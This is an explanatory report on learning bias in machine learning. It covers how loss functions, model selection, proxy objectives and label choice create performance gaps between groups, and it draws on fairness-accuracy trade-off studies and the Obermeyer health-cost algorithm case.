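# Learning bias: when training an AI system for effectiveness works against fairness

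## What learning bias is

Learning bias is a source of harm in machine learning that arises when developers' choices in training a model widen the differences in how well it works for different people. The most important of these choices is usually what to optimise. A bank that trains a model to be right about as many loan applicants as possible might get one that is right about nearly everyone in a large group but wrong about much of a small one. Harini Suresh and John Guttag, computer scientists at MIT, described learning bias in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021). The category applies to systems that sort people, such as tools for lending or hiring, and to language models, which developers train partly on people's approval of their answers.

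### From records to a finished model

Most systems that make predictions about people are built with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples. The textbook chapter *Classification* writes each example as a pair, (x, y). Here x is what the developers know about a case, and y, the target label, is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. In Suresh and Guttag's example of a loan-approval system, x might include an applicant's income, occupation and debt history, while y is whether the applicant paid back an earlier loan.

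A model is a function that turns x into a prediction. It contains adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is a search for the weights that make one further number, the loss, as small as possible. To get the loss, the computer compares each prediction with its label, assigns a penalty ℓ for the mismatch, and averages the penalties over all n training examples:

L = (1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

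For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual penalty is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The computer then repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to lower the average penalty, without taking into account anything the loss omits.

Every example counts equally in that average, so larger groups affect the result more. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, lists this as one way training can introduce unfairness, because a loss that treats all errors alike may favour reducing the majority's errors when the data contain few people from a minority.

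Developers usually train several models with different designs and settings and keep the best. To compare them, they need records the models have not seen, because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. In the loan illustration, a team with 1,000 records might train on 600, compare the models on 100 validation records, and keep 300 for a test. The team leaves the test records untouched until it has settled on a final model, so they give a fairer estimate of how that model will do on new applicants.

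So the team's priorities affect the model at least twice, through the loss and through the measure that ranks the candidates. These can differ, and many teams train on cross-entropy and then pick the model with the highest accuracy. The main objective is whichever measure takes priority in training or model choice. Birhane also warns about the ranking step, since settings tuned for overall accuracy can neglect a minority even if nobody changes the loss.

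The last choice comes after training. The model typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and someone must decide where "low risk" ends and "high risk" begins. *Classification* explains that if wrongly flagging a person and missing one are equally harmful, a cut-off at a probability of one half gives the fewest errors. If wrongly flagging a person is more harmful, the cut-off should be higher. Someone has to judge how harmful each mistake is, because the data do not contain that information.

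### The definition and its neighbours

Suresh and Guttag define learning bias as bias that arises when "modeling choices amplify performance disparities across different examples in the data". Their first example is the choice of objective, since prioritizing overall accuracy can undermine another aim, such as avoiding disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. They also say that techniques for protecting privacy or making a model smaller can reduce accuracy on under-represented data.

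Because the definition uses the word "amplify", a gap between groups is evidence of learning bias only if the developers could have trained or chosen another model with a smaller gap. The definition is a little narrower than the examples that follow it. In one of them, training on cross-entropy leaves a classifier with more false alarms than its setting can tolerate, but no groups are involved. As in the other examples, the loss omits an objective that the system must also achieve.

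Suresh and Guttag's framework lists seven sources of harm, roughly in the order they arise in a project. Historical bias comes from accurate data about an unjust world, representation bias from having too few examples of some people, and measurement bias from recording a poor substitute for what developers want to measure. Aggregation bias (using one model for groups that need different ones) and learning bias arise while developers build the model. Evaluation bias arises when they test it with unsuitable data or measures, and deployment bias when people use it for something other than its purpose.

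Learning bias was not in the 2019 version of the framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, which had only the other six categories. For the new category, the 2021 version cites Hooker's *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021), which argues against the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data and adds no harm of its own. Part of Hooker's argument is practical. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises it, repairing the data requires developers to know in advance which sensitive attributes are responsible for the harm, and to have complete and reliable labels for them, which they rarely do. If the model's design contributes to the harm, developers can also work on the design.

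Shrishak (2025), in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a report for the European Data Protection Board's pool of experts, uses the term "algorithm bias" for much the same thing as learning bias. Shrishak lists the objective function, the length of training and regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) among its causes, and holds that such choices can produce biased decisions even when the data is unbiased and properly sampled.

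Learning bias is most easily confused with measurement bias, which concerns the proxy that developers measure in place of what they want, such as past health costs in place of medical need. Suresh and Guttag use a story about two colleagues to show why it matters to identify the source of a bias correctly. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, so she adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A co-worker, whose hiring model rates few women as suitable, also adds more records of women, but nothing changes. His model was trained to predict ratings that people had given to candidates, and the added ratings carried the same prejudice.

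If the labels are sound but the model still does badly for a small group because errors on that group barely affect the average, better labels would not help much. Suresh and Guttag say the remedy should target the objectives and the learning process. They add that collecting more examples from the small group may also help, since learning bias can worsen a shortage of data.

A poor proxy and a one-sided objective often occur together. For example, a shop might train its recommendation system to maximise total revenue. Revenue is a doubtful proxy for how well the system serves customers, and big spenders contribute the most to the total. If the shop switched to a better measure of service but still maximised the total, frequent customers would dominate it. Weighting customers equally while still measuring revenue would treat them evenly, but by the wrong standard. Anyone looking for the cause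 of a gap therefore has to examine both the proxy and the objective.

"Learning bias" also has an older, unrelated meaning. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, give it as another name for inductive bias, a learner's preference for some hypotheses over others. Infinitely many functions fit any set of records perfectly, but most only memorise those records and are useless for new cases. Developers therefore have to restrict the search, for instance to straight-line relationships. Tom Mitchell called this kind of preference "bias" in 1980, and learning from examples is impossible without some of it. A model with too little bias fits the noise in its data, while one with too much fits old and new cases equally poorly.

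Bias in this older sense does not imply unfairness. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, treat every bias as a departure from some standard of symmetry, which may be good or bad depending on the case. On their account, the unequal treatment is of possible theories in inductive bias and of people in racial or gender bias. But Birhane points out that a linear model of a nonlinear relationship can perform worse for certain groups, so the choice of an inductive bias is one of the modelling choices that may produce learning bias in Suresh and Guttag's sense. The rest of this report uses "learning bias" only in that sense.

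### Counting the errors

Before saying that a model does worse for one group, we have to specify which errors count. As an illustration with invented figures, 60 of the 300 applicants in the loan test failed to repay and 240 repaid. The base rate, the share of people for whom the predicted outcome is actually true, is then 20%. The model flags 69 applicants as likely to default.

A confusion matrix sorts these people into four cells by predicted and actual outcome. Of the 69 people the model flagged, 45 defaulted (true positives) and 24 repaid (false positives). Of the 231 it did not flag, 216 repaid (true negatives) and 15 defaulted (false negatives). The common error rates are all calculated from these four counts and differ mainly in which people are counted in the denominator.

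| Measure | Share of whom? | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | everyone | right predictions | 261 of 300, 87% |
| False positive rate | people who repaid | wrongly flagged | 24 of 240, 10% |
| False negative rate | people who defaulted | missed | 15 of 60, 25% |
| False discovery rate | people flagged | wrongly flagged | 24 of 69, 35% |
| False positive share | everyone | wrongly flagged | 24 of 300, 8% |

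The same 24 people yield 10%, 35% or 8% depending on the denominator, so a "false positive" figure is ambiguous without one. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" also depend on which outcome counts as positive. Here the positive outcome is default, so a false positive is a creditworthy applicant whom the model flags as a risk. Suresh and Guttag take repayment as the positive outcome, which makes the same applicant a false negative. Accuracy combines the two mistakes in one figure, although Suresh and Guttag observe that applicants will care most about being refused a loan they deserve, and lenders about loans that aren't repaid.

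Accuracy can also be high when a model is useless. A model that predicted repayment for all 300 applicants would reach 80% accuracy and catch no defaults. *Classification* gives the example of a classifier that always predicts that a person will not die on the road next year. It would almost always be right but would give no information about the risk.

Each of these measures can be calculated separately for each group. A group gap is the difference between groups on any one measure, and the worst-group error is the highest error rate of any group.

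### Choosing between two models

In a hypothetical new set of 1,000 people, 900 are in group A and 100 are in group B. A team has trained two models on the same data and must choose one to use. Model 1 is right for 95% of group A and 60% of group B, while Model 2 is right for 90% of group A and 85% of group B.

Model 1 therefore predicts correctly for 855 people in A and 60 in B, a total of 915, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. Model 2 predicts correctly for 810 and 85, a total of 895, or 89.5%. A team that chooses by overall accuracy takes model 1, even though its group gap is 35 percentage points, compared with 5 for model 2, and its worst-group error is 40%, compared with 15%.

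The reason is in the weights. If a and b are the accuracies for the two groups, then

overall accuracy = 0.9 × a + 0.1 × b

and one point of accuracy for A is worth nine points for B. Model 2 gives up 5 points in A, so it would need a gain of 45 points in B merely to draw level. That would take it from 60% to 105%, which is impossible. Once model 2 had fallen five points behind in the larger group, nothing it did for the smaller one could have won it the comparison.

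If the groups were the same size, the two models would score 77.5% and 87.5%, and the team would choose model 2. The ranking reverses when group A makes up more than five sixths of the population, about 83%. Neither model gets better or worse for members of either group as that share changes.

The team has already trained a model with a gap of 5 points on its existing data, but its rule for choosing a model discards it. The fault therefore lies in the rule, though more records from group B might well help. This could also be called evaluation bias, since Suresh and Guttag note under that heading that aggregate measures can hide poor performance in a subgroup, and that people like a single figure because it makes models easy to compare. They also say that their categories overlap. For the team, the choice of category matters less than being able to change the rule in an afternoon.

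Model 2 may still be the wrong choice. It makes 20 more mistakes than model 1 in total, with 45 more in group A and 25 fewer in group B. If every mistake does the same small harm, there is a reasonable case for model 1. That case is weaker if the mistakes are wrongful refusals of credit that group B has trouble getting elsewhere. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether they are, because model 1's 40 errors in group B could be false positives, false negatives or any mixture of the two. Equal accuracy would not guarantee fairness either. The thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending as accurately as the historical data allow and may still discriminate.

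Choosing a model involves deciding how much a mistake in each group should count, and a team that ranks candidate models by overall accuracy makes that decision without discussing it. The interview study *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports that practitioners commonly confuse fairness with accuracy. It recommends that teams assess trade-offs between fairness and other objectives while scoping a project, and record which takes priority if they conflict.

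## When optimising one objective damages another

With only model 1 and model 2 to choose from, the team could gain 25 points of accuracy in group B only by giving up 5 points in group A. If it could also train a model that was right for 95% of group A and 85% of group B, it would not have to give up anything. A model is on the Pareto frontier if the team can improve one objective only by worsening another. A team should check whether its model is on this frontier before giving up accuracy for fairness.

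### A model of incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model mathematically how pursuing some objectives can damage others. They describe the state of the world with L attributes, each a number that is higher when things are better. The designer's true utility, U, rises with every attribute. Raising any attribute uses some of a limited shared resource, such as money, time or attention, and states that would need more than is available are impossible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

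The designer cannot write down everything of value, so they give the system a proxy objective that includes only some of the valued attributes. The system then changes the state step by step, raising the proxy until it is as high as the limit allows.

Their example is a content recommendation platform. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality (such as meaningful interactions), content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can sum to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

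Suppose all four attributes start at 5 and none can fall below zero. Their squares already add up to 100, so the system can raise revenue and engagement only by lowering diversity and well-being.

| Diversity and well-being (each) | Revenue and engagement (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 6.78 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
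| 1 | 7.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The trade-off gets worse with each step. The first step lowers diversity and well-being by 2 points in total and raises the proxy by 1.7, so the net loss is small. The last step lowers them by another 2 points but raises the proxy by only 0.14. The proxy still rises at every step, so someone who tracked only the proxy would miss the losses.

This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, which the philosopher Neth states in *Against Proxy Optimization* as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Revenue and engagement may indicate a platform's value fairly well until a system starts sacrificing other things to raise them.

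Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their Theorem 1 that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If community well-being, an omitted attribute, were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, freeing some of the shared resource, and use that resource to increase revenue. This would raise the proxy, so the system could not have finished optimising. The argument holds for any search method, regardless of how much the designers care about well-being.

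Ending at the floor isn't always harmful, since the omitted attributes might matter little. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which total value is certain to fall below any given level. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every level of utility, the states that respect the limit and have at least that utility must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

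To see why this is enough, suppose we choose any level of utility, u. The set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state, the system can still raise the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute and raising an included one, provided the floor is low enough. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u. A system that maximises the proxy therefore also ends below u.

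Diminishing returns usually create this situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of the shared resource. In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). When all four attributes are at 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1, and no transfer between them would help. Once revenue has risen to 7 and diversity has fallen to 1, their sensitivities are about 0.07 and 0.5, so a little of the resource would add seven times as much utility if it went back to diversity.

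### Two repairs

One fix is to let the objective refer to the full state of the world, so that the system can hold the omitted attributes at their current levels. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. Suppose the platform starts with spare capacity, at 3 for each attribute and 12 in total. Without the fix, the system reduces diversity and well-being to zero and ends with a total of 14.1. If it has to keep them at 3, revenue and engagement rise to 6.4 each and the total reaches 18.8, close to the maximum of 20.

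The system must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult. Fixing the problem is easier for a classifier when the team already knows which groups might lose out. The team could require that no group's accuracy fall below its present level while overall accuracy rises.

The other repair is to update the proxy over time. At regular intervals, the designers look at the state and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. Suppose the platform begins with a random feed that scores 7 each for diversity and well-being and 1 each for revenue and engagement, a total of 16. Revenue and engagement have much higher sensitivities than the other two at this point, so a proxy made of them is a good choice. Optimising it raises the total to 20, when all four attributes reach 5. If the designers then leave the same proxy in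 place, the total falls to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes improves true utility for small enough changes. This holds only if the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise an included one. An inefficient system could destroy most of the platform's diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and against the worst such system the designers can do no better than to switch it off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react between inspections. The strongest result combines the two repairs. If the designers repeatedly choose a proxy from the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all other attributes fixed, the state converges to the best one possible.

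### Objectives that leave nothing out

The rule that chose model 1 included both groups, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Because it did not omit group B, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not cover this case.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In its example, an automated restaurant manager tries to increase both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. Depending on the rates in its objective, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely, even though more satisfaction always raises its score.

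The effect appears with just two attributes under the recommendation example's limit. If both really matter equally, the best state has 7.07 of each, for a total of 14.1. If the system weights them 0.9 and 0.1, it chooses 9.9 of the first and 1.1 of the second, and the total drops to 11.0.

Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy of this kind can lead to an outcome as bad as the worst point on the Pareto frontier, but no worse. Including every attribute therefore rules out losses that bring no gain elsewhere, but it does not protect a group from points on the frontier that are terrible for it. They stress that they have shown only that harmful proxies exist. Their model does not address how likely training is to produce one.

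An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards a goal as if the step were valuable in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how damaging this can be with a three-state example. A system waits in a common state, where it earns nothing, for a chance to move to an intermediate state. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1 but leads to the goal, which gives a large reward. The system then returns to the common state.

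Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A system that always continues to the goal gets 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the designers' reward is correct except that it gives 5 for each step in the intermediate state. The system can then get 5 per step by staying there permanently, compared with about 1 per step by continuing to the goal. If it stays, its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Time is the scarce resource here because the system cannot be in two states at once.

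Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment, even slightly confusing means with ends leads to the worst outcome if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. Systems that learn rewards from people's choices are prone to this confusion. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may care only about health, but a common learning method would infer that they like vegetables. The theorem applies only to the three-state example, though Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever a system can rarely reach the goal but can stay at a step that people value for what it leads to.

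### Where the argument fails

These results rest on assumptions that a team can check. The most important is that every attribute uses the same limited resource and the system reaches that limit. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the system can then improve one attribute only by making another worse. The model therefore assumes that objectives conflict, which is what a team wants to find out.

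In machine learning, there is often no limit past which improving one objective must damage another, or the model is far from it. A team that corrects wrong labels or adds an informative feature may reduce errors in every group. Training tax-audit models on a better objective, for example, improved both revenue and fairness. Many things people value also rise and fall together in the situations a system can bring about, which makes it hard for the system to sacrifice one for another.

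Neth raises a different objection, that the floors may prevent the harm. In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, neither of which can fall below zero, and the proxy is happiness alone. The limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Full optimisation ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. That is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. The platform that began at 3 for each attribute also gained from optimisation, even without a repair, because it started with so much unused capacity.

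Neth also argues that the compactness condition excludes too much. It rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy can do harm in those cases too. A team therefore can't tell whether optimising a proxy will do harm by checking the conditions of Theorem 2. A more practical test, based on Theorem 1, is whether the best achievable outcome leaves the omitted attributes at their minimum. Full optimisation of the proxy will miss that outcome unless it does, and in that case the proxy may do no harm. Neth gives an example in which the attribute in the proxy is always worth twice as much as the omitted one and uses the same amount of resource, so maximising the proxy also maximises true value.

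The theorems also assume that optimisation continues to the end, whereas real training stops at some point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that if an agent's capabilities are limited enough, some imperfect proxy will still lead it to improve on present conditions, even though a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe with one. How soon a team should stop depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it makes the true goal worse. The strong form appears when extreme errors in the proxy are common compared with extreme values of the goal.

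### How much accuracy fairness has cost

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, explains when a classifier's accuracy should, in theory, conflict with its fairness. If the most accurate model makes more errors for one group, and nobody can improve its accuracy for that group, the only way to equalise the errors is to make the model worse for everyone else. In practice, developers can often improve accuracy for that group. The study cites projects that improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had.

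*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) gave early evidence that models could be made fairer with almost no loss of accuracy. It examined four settings in which a programme could help only some of those in need. In Johnson County, Kansas, a model chose 500 people for mental health outreach intended to keep them out of jail. Other models ranked apartment buildings in San Jose for safety inspections and identified 10,000 students in El Salvador who might drop out. In the fourth setting, a hypothetical programme based on public data, a model picked out 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their crowdfunding targets.

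The main objective was precision, the share of selected people who had the predicted outcome. The fairness objective was equal recall across groups. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the model selected. All four settings had large gaps in recall at first. In Kansas, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250%.

Rodolfa and colleagues then gave each group its own cut-off score. They set the cut-offs on past data so that recall was equal across groups and the list stayed the same length, then tested them on a later period. Fairness improved substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. They also tested many models on one period of the Kansas data. Every model had a significant disparity before adjustment, so choosing a different one would not have been enough. Adjusting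 the cut-offs changed precision by an average of only 0.0006.

An example with invented figures suggests how this can happen. Suppose a programme with 500 places replaces 50 people whose probability of need is 52% with 50 whose probability is 48%. On average, it would reach two fewer people in need, lowering precision by 0.4 percentage points. The model gives people just above and just below the cut-off similar probabilities of need, so exchanging them has little effect on precision.

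The differences in precision were not statistically significant, but with so few time periods to compare, the tests could have missed a modest loss. The one-point ceiling is better evidence, but it comes from programmes that offer help to a fixed number of people and use one measure of fairness. A lender or a court may face a different situation.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that the trade-off looks inevitable because researchers evaluate one algorithm at a time. A team can also change the features, the data sources, the definition of who is in the data and much else, and the best trade-offs across all those choices are better than one would expect from any single model. This is a good reason to search widely before accepting a loss. But their claim that trade-offs are generally negligible goes beyond the evidence from Rodolfa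 and colleagues, and more recent results are mixed.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports eight evaluations in different fields, five of which measured the loss of accuracy. In one, FairGround, three types of model each reduced the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions by 96% to 97%. Gradient boosting lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy and logistic regression lost 14.8, but a random forest lost only 1.0. On medical survey data, the loss was between 7 and 13 points. On student data, one model lost 7.6 points for a modest improvement, and another lost as much while its disparity got worse. Part of these losses came from a change in the decision objective that accompanied the constraint. No type of model lost the least accuracy in every evaluation, so a team can't predict the loss from the type of model it uses.

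The amount of accuracy lost in making a model fairer also depends on the method. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) compares several methods on COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffended. An ordinary model had an accuracy of 68.1% and a gap of 0.242 in error rates between groups. The best method reduced the gap to 0.130 with an accuracy of 67.8%, a loss smaller than the variation between runs. Two other methods lost about eight percentage points of accuracy and still left gaps above 0.2. A team that had tried only those two would have blamed fairness for a loss of accuracy that came mostly from the method.

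Some conflicts remain even with the best possible method. In a test described in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), even an oracle, the ideal classifier that the researchers compared with their own, lost accuracy when it had to meet four fairness requirements at once. The loss may disappear with fewer requirements, which is one reason to choose fairness measures carefully, especially since some conflict with each other.

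### When an accuracy term does the same work

Researchers may also credit a fairness term with an improvement that a simpler change would have produced. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) studies models that predict how much patients would benefit from care. A separate calculation then divides a limited budget between them. The paper uses records of 48,784 patients, about 11% of them Black, and uses chronic conditions and avoidable medical costs to construct each patient's "true" benefit.

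Wang and Chen measured three things, each of which is better when lower. Decision regret is how much less fair the division of care is than it would have been with perfect predictions. Disparity is the average distance between each group's prediction error and the mean error across groups. The third measure is the prediction error itself. Their largest neural network produced these averages over five runs:

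| Trained to reduce | Decision regret | Disparity | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.139 | 21.2 | 118.9 |
| Decision regret only | 0.129 | 71.0 | 270.3 |
| Decision regret and disparity | 0.129 | 27.2 | 144.5 |
| Decision regret and prediction error | 0.129 | 27.3 | 129.5 |

Wang and Chen found that training on decision regret alone gave the best decisions but by far the largest disparity. Adding a fairness term reduced the disparity from 71.0 to 27.2 without making the decisions worse. The fairness term wasn't essential, though, because adding a term for ordinary prediction error instead reduced the disparity to 27.3, a difference well within run-to-run variation. The model had been inaccurate about everyone, and the disparity shrank as its predictions became more accurate.

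The accuracy and fairness terms did have different effects in a synthetic test, in which Wang and Chen could control how different the groups were. At a fairly high level of imbalance, training on decision regret alone gave a disparity of 0.176. An accuracy term lowered it to 0.150 and a fairness term to 0.102, with decision regret almost unchanged. The fairness term helped little when the groups were alike and helped more as they diverged. So a team should try an accuracy term for comparison before deciding it needs a fairness term, and should expect the accuracy term to fall short if one group's outcomes are much harder to predict.

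### Estimating the best attainable trade-off

These experiments compare trained models, and a better model might exist. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate the frontier itself. They need only each person's group and a soft label, c, which is the probability that the true answer is yes given the available features.

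The most accurate rule predicts "yes" whenever c is at least one half. Its probability of being wrong about a person is the smaller of c and 1 − c, which is 0.1 for someone with a c of 0.9. The average of these probabilities is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any model could reach with those features.

Making the predictions fairer means reversing some of them, and each reversal adds |2c − 1| expected errors. This is zero for a person with a c of 0.5, 0.1 for someone at 0.55 and 0.8 for someone at 0.9. Reversing the least certain predictions first therefore narrows a gap with the fewest added errors, so the first improvements in fairness reduce accuracy very little and later ones reduce it more.

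Sharma and colleagues trace the whole curve by minimising the error rate plus λ times the unfairness, where λ is the fairness weight. Under demographic parity, which requires equal shares of positive predictions in each group, the best cut-offs are

1/2 + λ/(2π₁) for one group and 1/2 − λ/(2π₀) for the other,

where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population. If the groups are the same size and λ is 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.6 and 0.4. When one group is smaller its cut-off moves further, since each reversal there has a larger effect on the group's rate. The method uses part of the records to set the cut-offs and the rest to measure error and unfairness. Repeating this for different values of λ gives the curve.

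Sharma and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, on images that many people had labelled, and on Adult, a dataset widely used in fairness research. On average over five runs, their curve lay below those of the trained methods they compared it with, so a lower error was possible at the same level of unfairness. One other estimation method often gave a still lower curve for demographic parity, but Sharma and colleagues explain that it computes a different bound, which real models may be unable to reach. Many of the trained methods did not reach the Bayes error even with no fairness requirement, so some of the accuracy they appeared to lose to fairness was lost through faulty training.

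A team can compare its own model with such a curve. If the model has a noticeably higher error rate than the curve at the same gap, the team may be able to improve accuracy, fairness or both without making either worse. If the model is on the curve, the slope shows how much the error rate would rise as the gap narrows, and the team has to judge whether the fairer model is worth the extra errors.

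The comparison is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. For the Adult dataset, these came from a logistic regression, so errors in that model carry over to the curve. The guarantees also assume accurate soft labels, and small groups require more data. Even a perfect estimate would describe the trade-off only for the features and labels the team already has. A more informative feature could lower the whole curve, and if the recorded outcomes reflect prejudice, the extra "errors" that appear when a model is made fairer may be corrections of that prejudice.

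## Choosing what the model is trained to predict

Before training begins, the choice of target label can already determine who gets help. Suppose a clinic has ten places in a support programme and ranks its patients by predicted hospital bills. Even a model that predicted bills perfectly would pick the ten patients with the largest bills. If some equally sick patients have smaller bills because they live far from a hospital, the programme will miss them, and training the model to predict bills more accurately would make it miss them more reliably. This is an example of label bias, a systematic difference between the recorded label and the outcome that matters.

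### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm at a large academic hospital. Outsiders can rarely see how such products work, but these researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, along with the patients' later health records.

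The researchers compared 6,079 insured Black patients with 43,539 insured White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

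The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and other measurements also showed that they had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

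Both results can be true because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest this may be because poorer patients struggle to get to appointments even when insured, and because Black patients trust the health system less or doctors treat them differently. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how sick Black patients are.

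To see how much this affected selection, the researchers simulated repeatedly replacing a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients actually had, which a real model would have to predict, so 46.5% shows the size of the disparity rather than what retraining would achieve.

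The researchers then trained three models of their own, without using race as an input, on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their label. The first predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

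| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was the best of the three at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but none was far behind on the other outcomes. However, the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A team that looked only at predictive performance could have justified choosing any of the three.

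Predicting total costs was defensible, since one aim of the programme was to save money. But these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on things like primary care. Knowing this gives a reason to predict avoidable costs or illness instead.

Doctors' involvement did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment at each score level would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If doctors had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

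The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and kept the same predictors and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

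### Testing a label

Some of the same researchers later worked with dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), they report that the most common cause of bias they found was training a model to predict the wrong thing. This was far more common than a model predicting the right thing but doing so inaccurately for an underserved group. Their standard is that two people with the same score should have the same needs.

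Ordinary accuracy checks cannot reveal a bad label, because they compare the predictions with that label. A team can test one in five steps:

1. Name the ideal outcome. This means asking what decision the score informs and what the person making it would most like to know. In the *Playbook*'s example, a manager says only that the algorithm predicts "risk". The auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts costs, when the manager needs to know whose health is likely to get worse.
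2. List the labels available, including the one the model already uses. The hospital had total costs, avoidable costs, diagnoses and laboratory results.
3. Compare groups on the ideal outcome at equal score. If Y is the ideal outcome and R the score, the average of Y among people with R = r should be the same in every group, for each value of r. It helps to repeat the comparison with the current label as Y. If the groups match on the label but differ on the ideal outcome, the label is probably at fault.
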